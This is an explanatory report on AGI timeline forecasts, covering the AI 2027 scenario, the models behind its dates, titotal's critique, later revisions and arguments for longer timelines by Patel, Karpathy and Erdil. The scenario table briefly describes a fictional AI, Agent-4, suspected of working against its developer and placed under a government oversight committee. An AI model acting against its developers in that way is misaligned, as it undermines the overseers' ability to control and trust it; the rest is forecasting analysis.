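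In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, Kokotajlo got many things wrong but anticipated $100 million training runs, American controls on chip exports and models that write out their reasoning. For AI 2027, the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

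### What happens in the scenario, and when

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. These are the events in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* that a reader could most easily compare with reality:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents sometimes save hours or days of work. |
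| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's latest public model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Its new data centres will allow 10²⁸. |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. |
| Mid-2026 | China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, begins to merge its AI research into one national effort. |
| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in a year, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. |
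| January 2027 | A new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress. |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2. |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. Algorithmic progress runs at four times its normal pace. |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 and announces that it has achieved AGI. |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Algorithmic progress runs at 50 times its normal pace. |
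| October 2027 | A newspaper publishes a leaked memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company, and the government sets up a committee to oversee it. |

The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on. The December date for superintelligence comes from the second ending.

Revenue and stock prices are easy to check, but the pace of algorithmic progress is much harder because it is measured against an imaginary OpenBrain that has no AI. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, since they mostly extend existing trends. For 2027, it says events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that the world was moving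 70–90% as fast as the scenario.

### The year in the title was not the authors' median

AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 for both a superhuman coder and AGI, while Lifland's was 2030 for the coder and 2031 for AGI.

The most likely year and the median can be far apart, because AGI can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. In one version of Lifland's model, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2026, but the median was August 2027.

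Even a story made entirely of likely events is unlikely to come true as a whole. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group tried to pick the most likely outcome on the big questions but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. Whether a detail turns out to be right is therefore only weak evidence about whether the dates are.

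### Extending the time horizon to a superhuman coder

The forecast behind the scenario concerns the event of March 2027, the arrival of a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition does not require research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running.

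Their first method extends METR's trend until models can finish tasks long enough for a superhuman coder. It needs these inputs, most of which have a wide range:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | – |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months of work | 16 hours to 2 years |
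| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 2 weeks to 30 months |
| Head start of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1 week to 6 months |

Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would probably be good enough. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers were slower than a company's best engineers. Nikola Jurkovic thought a much shorter horizon might be enough, since METR's testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

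A computer program picks a value for each input from its range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median date was in 2027 with either man's inputs.

That is surprisingly early compared with a steady trend. Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the 15 minutes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage. Reaching it would take 16.3 doublings, which at 4.5 months each would end in April 2031. The program gave an earlier date partly because its assumptions included AI speeding up AI research. It also allowed for the doublings to become shorter.

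### What "superexponential" growth does to the date

Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, for example at 4.5 months, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. In those runs of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Both gave a 10% chance to subexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% longer than the last.

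If the first doubling takes a time *T*, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

$$T + 0.9T + 0.9^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10T$$

The first *n* doublings take 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which approaches 10*T* as *n* grows. If *T* is 4.5 months, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, with most of the growth near the end. The table does not include any help from AI in the research.

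| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1.6 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1,200 years rather than ten, its predicted arrival is only four months later on the accelerating curve, compared with 31 months later on the ordinary curve. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree so much about the required horizon and still get the same year.

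The date depends heavily on the 10%, however. The horizon would become infinite in September 2032 if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and around the start of 2027 if each took 20% less. Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to expect some acceleration but didn't derive the 10% from data.

They argued mainly that longer tasks eventually stop being harder in new ways. Someone who can carry out a one-month project has most of the skills for a two-month project, but going from one-day to two-day projects may require more learning. They also pointed out that METR's doubling time had been shorter since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, though the figure since 2024 rested on few models.

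A third argument is that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic admitted in a footnote that this might not follow from METR's definition, which counts a model's successes without comparing them with a person's. For example, a model that beats every human at ten-year projects but still fails at most of them has a 50% horizon below ten years.

### Adding up the gaps after a benchmark

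Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts with RE-Bench, the seven machine-learning research problems in METR's collection. He and Jurkovic used five of them. Typical human testers scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when only the best of many attempts counted. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, a score that only about 5% of human attempts would beat. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

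An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job. The forecasters therefore listed what else it would need and estimated how many months each step would take if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates. These are the medians, in months:

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
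| Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large collections of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learn the company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
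| Anything the forecasters forgot | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program draws a value from a range around each number, adds the results and shortens the total to allow for AI's growing help with research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Algorithms accounted for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, so overall progress would be about 4.75 times as fast.

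The first objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that people are bad at listing such gaps. Each time AI has passed a test, researchers have noticed other abilities it lacked. A reply on the same page concedes that this is a warning sign, but argues that earlier tests were more obviously far from AGI. The row for forgotten gaps is meant to allow for this problem. Its values are necessarily guesses, and FutureSearch's was almost three times Lifland's.

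The forecasters then adjusted the results for things that neither method covered. The last column gives their overall view of when a superhuman coder would arrive.

| Median in April 2025 | Time-horizon method | Gaps method | Overall view | 80% range of overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

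According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added a year because governments might intervene, a war over Taiwan might disrupt the industry, and leading companies might suffer setbacks or prioritize something other than building a superhuman coder.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

On 19 June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which attacked both methods at length. He did not claim to be an AI expert, but he knew how to judge a numerical model, and the program was only about 300 lines long. He mainly criticized the accelerating curve, which he thought had too little theoretical or empirical support for a forecast that relied on it so heavily.

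One problem is that the accelerating curve's forecast depends very little on the measured time horizon it starts from. If METR had made a huge mistake and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon were 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, Sonnet would be almost six doublings further behind. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that would delay the ten-year horizon by 27 months, but on the accelerating curve the delay would be less than four months.

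Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that much should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential, because the reasons to expect superexponential growth apply mainly to long tasks. This is a fair point about how to use the model, but it also implies that the April version could give misleading results, since that version fixed the chance of superexponential growth at the start of each run, whatever the horizon. Lifland's 7 May revision made such growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones.

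titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data badly. A rough check with METR's 50% horizons gives a mixed result. Run backwards from early 2025, the accelerating curve takes 24 months to get from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60, and in reality this took 23. But it takes 96 months to get from GPT-2's two seconds to the same point, which really took 72. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months misses by about as much in the other direction, with 49 months. So the curve's fit to the past is poor over six years, but the ordinary curve at the same speed does no better. The stronger objection is that curves that agree about the past few years can differ enormously about the next few.

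Lifland and his colleagues conceded several other points:

- A graph they had posted on Twitter did not show a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and they apologised for it.
- They withdrew one argument for acceleration, which relied on companies releasing their models sooner after training than they used to.
- They agreed that the highest possible score on RE-Bench was a guess, though they preferred a guess to fitting no curve at all.
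- They agreed that their RE-Bench forecast was inconsistent with their time-horizon forecast, and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench altogether.

They still considered theirs the "least bad" model of AI timelines and asked titotal which one he preferred. He thought that nobody should make decisions with a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data, and that no AGI model meets that standard. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly sides with the authors, arguing that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* is more favourable to him. While experimenting with the program, its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious.

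The May revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the gaps method. titotal had written most of his critique before he saw the revision, and he thought most of his objections still applied. The largest change was to correct Lifland's assumption that research would not get harder as the easy discoveries ran out. This correction had little to do with the curve, and it added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and eight to the gaps forecast.

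He and his colleagues also later found a bug. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the factor halfway between the two was meant to be 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months too early.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of the year the group replaced both methods with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still relies on METR's time horizon, but the horizon's growth now depends on effective compute instead of calendar time. In the model, if companies can't buy chips as fast as before, the horizon takes longer to double.

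The model starts from projections of the leading company's computing power and number of researchers. Like Davidson's model, it has a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, the time horizon lengthens and AI does more of the coding, so the company runs its experiments sooner and finds better algorithms faster, which raises effective compute further.

In the model, the company has an Automated Coder when the horizon reaches the required length. With this AI, which may use 5% of the company's computing power, the company would be as productive without its programmers as it would be with them and no AI. This is a lower standard than the April forecast set for its superhuman coder, which also had to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

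After that, progress depends mainly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. With coding automated, the company quickly runs short of computing power for experiments, so it gains more from choosing them better than from writing code faster. Once AI matches the taste of the best human researcher, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher and no longer needs people for its research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With median inputs, taste improves too slowly, and if nothing else is improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In the 2025 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. But the uncertainty is large, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's runs.

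### Why the new dates were three to five years later

With median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 with accelerating growth and September 2028 with ordinary exponential growth. The new date is therefore later by about five years or a little over three, depending on which old result is used. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the announcement, put the delay at about three years.

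The group divided the five-year delay roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people | 1 year |

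Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the group expected. Most of the rest came from changed assumptions, particularly about how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding.

The original model had treated a permanent doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the rate at which algorithms improve, which is wrong if discoveries get harder. Suppose each further improvement in algorithms requires doubling the total research done so far, and this total normally doubles every year. If AI then permanently makes the company's researchers twice as productive, the total eventually becomes twice as large as it would have been. That puts the company one year ahead of where it would have been, but the lead stops growing. To keep accelerating, the company needs AI that makes its researchers increasingly productive.

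With his own inputs, Lifland got a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his overall forecast to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. He had made a similar adjustment in April, when he forecast 2030 despite the model's 2028 result, and he thought the later revisions had proved him right.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. The superexponential assumption still had a large effect. Changing only this assumption to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and the faster doubling time of about four months that METR had measured since 2024, it arrived in 2030. He preferred superexponential growth because he read a time horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would be better off hiring a person. Under that reading, an AI that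 is better than people at every task needs an infinite horizon. METR doesn't measure horizons that way, however, so titotal's complaint about the curve still applied to the new model.

Simpler calculations gave similar dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the larger model's conclusions held with most of the detail removed. The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The agreement is modest evidence for these dates, since METR's version shares the larger model's basic structure and no industry has ever sustained such growth until it made up most of the world economy.

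### Did Kokotajlo move AGI to 2034?

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers reported that month that he had postponed his forecast, and some readers thought he now expected AGI in 2034, which he had not said.

Here AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, it would have to be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. The two men's medians for this target were:

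| | April 2025 | July–August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

The confusion probably began on the model's website, which at first showed results based on Lifland's inputs. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others treated these results as Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland's median for AGI was close to 2034, and Kokotajlo had mentioned 2034 only as the arrival date of an Automated Coder under an assumption he didn't favour.

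Several articles also compared the scenario's date of 2027, which was the most likely year in the old forecast, with medians in the new one. This makes the change look larger than it was, and comparing dates for different milestones can exaggerate it further. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. According to comments under the post, the group wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that its article contained any mistake.

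Kokotajlo's median had moved much further between 2018 and the end of 2022, from about 2070 to 2027. When the new model came out, he wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to revise his forecast accordingly within a few months.

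## 2025: why many forecasts moved later

In 2025, other forecasters besides Kokotajlo and Lifland also pushed back their AGI dates. In April 2026, FutureSearch charted the forecasts of people who had given an AGI date at least twice and had indicated how uncertain they were. Unlike the Metaculus median, a chart that follows individuals can't shift just because new people join.

In 2023 and 2024 most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, though a few, such as Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, did not. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again.

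The forecasts in the chart are only loosely comparable. FutureSearch accepted forecasts of anything close to AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, so a forecast of a superhuman coder can appear beside one of the automation of 99% of remote work. It also rounded the forecasts to four points in time and guessed many of the uncertainty ranges. Some forecasts may therefore have moved because their target changed, as Amodei's partly did.

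Even Ege Erdil, one of the best-known defenders of long timelines, had shortened his forecast since 2023. In a 2023 discussion called *AI Timelines*, he estimated that automating 99% of remote jobs would take 40 years, compared with Cotra's estimate of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of four. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, a target at least as hard.

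AI progress did not slow down in 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks and, by his reading, rose two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but he knows of none that shows a slowdown. By October 2025, people were disappointed that reasoning models seemed to generalise less than they had hoped and that agents were too unreliable to use. Much of the public also saw GPT-5 as a flop, although it was on the existing trend.

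### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast later in 2025, even though progress that year was fast. At the start of the year, he had thought it quite plausible that progress would be exceptionally fast, with companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, and also getting much larger training runs to work. In that case, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using then (214 minutes on the revised set).

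Horizons were still growing about 50% faster in 2025 than over the longer run. But Greenblatt saw no large jump, and he thought the faster growth might reflect a single step up with o3 in April. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. His median therefore moved only a little later.

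Greenblatt expected the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success to double about every 170 days. Growing from about 26 minutes to a month would take 8.6 doublings, or about four years. He then allowed roughly two years to reach automated research engineering, because tests are tidier than real jobs, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. This put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. Kokotajlo's dates were earlier partly because he gave a 35% chance that task length would double about twice as fast before reaching one month, while Greenblatt gave that a 10% or 15% chance.

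One reader objected that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible, so it was a poor guide to what companies could do. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research (2025) that he had changed his forecast mostly because of the year as a whole. He also accepted that the same evidence could support earlier dates, because growth at or above the trend made it less likely that progress would level off soon after GPT-4. That was a reason to raise the probability for 2033, but he thought the lack of a leap in capability mattered slightly more.

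A forecaster with consistent beliefs should expect the changes in her probabilities to average zero, but she can still expect to move later more often than earlier if the moves earlier are larger. Suppose Greenblatt had given an exceptionally fast 2025 a 25% chance (he named no figure). An ordinary year lowered his probability from 25% to 15%, so a fast one should have raised it to 55%, because 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.25. Anyone who takes the chance of a leap in progress seriously should therefore move later in most years and much earlier in the year a leap comes. So the reversals on FutureSearch's chart don't show that the forecasters were following fashion, though people who read the same posts can also overreact together.

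Greenblatt's expected growth rate soon looked too low. At 170 days per doubling, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 7.5 hours by February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, but most estimates in mid-2026 also suggested faster growth than he had expected.

### Three forecasts with dates

Greenblatt moved his forecast later because a leap he had thought possible didn't happen. Others argued that AI lacked something that more of the same training might not provide. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this argument in a June 2025 essay (Patel, 2025). In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that AGI was about a decade away.

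| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI automates all remote work | About 30% within 10 years, median about 20 years |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 50% by 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
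| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI, with agents that work like an employee or an intern | About ten years, no probability |

These dates are much sooner than the phrase "long timelines" suggests. Patel's date for AI that learns on the job is within about a year of Greenblatt's median for automated AI research, and Patel expected such AI to change the world quickly.

### Models that do not learn on the job

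Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and writing essays with him. He rated them five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, which should have suited them well. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting. A model could improve within a session as he corrected it, but it lost those improvements when the session ended.

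He argued that people are useful at work more because they build up context and learn from their failures than because of raw intelligence. Models couldn't do this, he said, and written instructions were a poor substitute. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes. He also saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, however many separate tasks the models could do.

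Commenters beneath the essay dispute different premises. Greenblatt thinks human learning on the job is much like reinforcement learning, since people notice what went well or badly and adjust. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but these are differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thinks agents were held back on a three-hour programming task mostly by poor judgement and confusion, which learning on the job would not fix.

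Kokotajlo accepts that continual learning looks several years away at the normal pace of research. But he expects AI to automate coding by about 2028, and thinks research would then go so fast that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the year. He therefore disagrees with Patel mostly about how much AI will speed up AI research.

Patel offered a new argument in a December essay, available as a forum copy titled *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that if models will soon learn such things by themselves, this is a waste of money, and if they won't, AGI is not close. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi says he is less sceptical about many of Patel's points. The argument does seem too simple, because a model that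 can use Excel earns money now, so the spending could make sense even if the company expected to replace the method in two years.

In December 2025 tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin had seen no progress on continual learning, and the best explanation he knew of for the improvement was more data, computation and reinforcement learning. Models could complete long chains of steps because they made fewer mistakes at each one. Patel was right that models lacked continual learning, but agents became useful without it. Programming is also the field where he had expected written summaries to work best, since so much of the context is already text. Neither of the dates he forecast has passed.

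Patel expects the probability of AGI arriving in any one year to fall sharply if it does not arrive soon. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year, but limits on chips, power and money would end that growth around 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. On this view, a forecaster who moves the median three years later may have to move the later part of the distribution by decades.

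### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy based his date on about 15 years of working in AI, during which he had watched many predictions fail. The remaining problems seemed to him solvable but hard, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me" (*Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported his remark that the industry was presenting its agents as amazing when they were "slop". According to Willison, Karpathy's standard for an agent was one that you would hire and work with like an employee or an intern, not just a program that uses tools.

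This kind of forecast has no premise to dispute, but the evidence behind it can change. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. Karpathy certainly reversed his view of coding agents, but he gave no new date for AGI in the remark, and a tool can transform programming without being able to hold a job.

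Karpathy also expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy*. This is separate from his ten-year forecast for AGI, and either forecast could be wrong even if the other is right.

### Erdil's case from revenue and computing power

Erdil gives the most detailed argument, which begins with revenue. He estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work that can be done remotely, and AI that did all of it might bring in revenue on that scale. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

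He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He says the exact figure hardly matters, because any allowance for a slowdown implies a wait of several decades. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Starting from the $100 billion or so that buyers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024, it takes 7.6 doublings to reach $20 trillion. If the first takes a year, the total wait is:

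| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 18 years |
| 30% | 34 years |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the conclusion depends on how strong the slowdown is. In addition, revenue measures how much people pay for AI, which may lag behind what AI can do.

Erdil's second premise is that AI can't speed up its own development enough to outpace the trend. He argues that research is messy work, so automating it should be about as hard as automating remote work in general. Researchers also need computing power and data for experiments, which extra thinking can't replace. He gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms improve ten times as fast for several months while the stock of chips less than doubles. He calls his arguments on this point "not very strong".

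The third premise concerns the computing power needed to run the workers. Computers are vastly faster than people at arithmetic, which human brains did not evolve to do, but Erdil put their advantage at less than tenfold on newer, agent-like tasks. He expects that advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that people do well. Automating all remote work would then need at least as much computation as the brains now doing it. If the price of computation keeps falling as it has, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would pay for about 10²⁶ operations a second, ten times his estimate for all human brains combined.

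This is a cautious threshold, since only some people do remote work. The date it is reached also depends heavily on how fast the supply of chips grows. At the end of 2024 Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, roughly 1/2,000 of the total for eight billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each. Wiblin says that the world's AI computing power is tripling every year. At that rate it would match all human brains near the end of 2031. He doubts that the rate can last, because the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, and by 2030 AI will be using a large share of all chips.

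Evidence from 2026 mostly counts against Erdil's economic premises. He had noted that AI revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise. In the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fast enough to multiply by eight in a year, far outpacing the supply of chips. The price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip rose by 50% after December, even though far better chips were available. Six months of growth is weak evidence about the next 20 years, but it isn't the slowdown he expected.

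His claim about messy work has held up better. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Results were far worse when models had to decide for themselves what needed doing:

- In a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models ended with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The test's designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000.
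- In Stockholm the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
- On AA-Briefcase, which sets a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the best model completed everything required in about 3% of the tasks.

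Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the second result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Wiblin, who recorded these figures in early July 2026, thought the models were clearly improving, but he pointed out that nobody had found a way to measure whether the gap between tidy and messy work was closing. Without such a measure, Greenblatt and Erdil can look at the same results and disagree about how long the gap will last, with Greenblatt expecting two years and Erdil expecting twenty.

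### Claims about cost and adoption

Some arguments for a slower future are mainly about whether people will use AI, not when it will become capable. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent gains depend heavily on using more computation. A developer pays once to train a better model, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question. Wiblin raised the same concern in January 2026, suggesting that longer thinking might explain more than half of the improvement during 2025. If so, AI could cost more than the people it was meant to replace.

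He has since largely withdrawn the argument because of an analysis by Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. As models became able to complete longer tasks in METR's collection, the cost of using AI for them stayed at around 3% of the cost of paying a person. Models were thinking for hundreds or thousands of times longer than a few years earlier, mainly because they were doing much bigger jobs. They could think for roughly 30 times longer again before costing as much as a person, though this would be a one-time benefit and might be small. This is a single analysis of mostly software tasks, and AI's relative cost could be much higher for messy work.

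The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, so AI's economic effects will take a long time to arrive even if its abilities advance quickly. The strongest reply is again that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, which is hard to explain if businesses were barely using its models. But that is only about 0.2% of Erdil's $20 trillion. Slow adoption could delay transformative AI by decades, though it would not delay HLMI.

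### The wrong path, and the AAAI survey

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus make the more basic objection that language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence, so improving them brings AGI no closer. Marcus had already argued in Nautilus in 2022 that deep learning fails on inputs too unlike its training data. One system labelled an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. The objection doesn't by itself imply a date for AGI, since somebody might find a better path next year.

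The best evidence against it comes from mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose language model, using ordinary written reasoning and no mathematical software, had disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin was only partly impressed, because the model had worked methodically through known techniques and the ingredients were already in the literature, although mathematicians usually work that way too. However, models get unusually clear feedback in mathematics, so success there doesn't show that language models can learn to run a café.

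Many researchers shared LeCun's and Marcus's doubts in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

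The figure may come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 150) chose robots and other embodied AI. The wording is also vague. TechSpot took it to mean adding more computing power and data to current models, but it could also include new kinds of reinforcement learning. If such training produced the gains of 2026, a respondent who had meant only bigger models could still claim to have been right.

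In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic rather than trained networks. The model that later disproved the conjecture about distances had no symbolic tools, which counts against that view.

The respondents behind the 76% weren't asked when AGI would arrive, though the figure is sometimes quoted as evidence that it is far away. The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The two groups differ, but their answers are compatible if researchers expect someone to find the missing methods within about two decades.

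## 2026: measured speed-ups in AI research and forecasts for 2027

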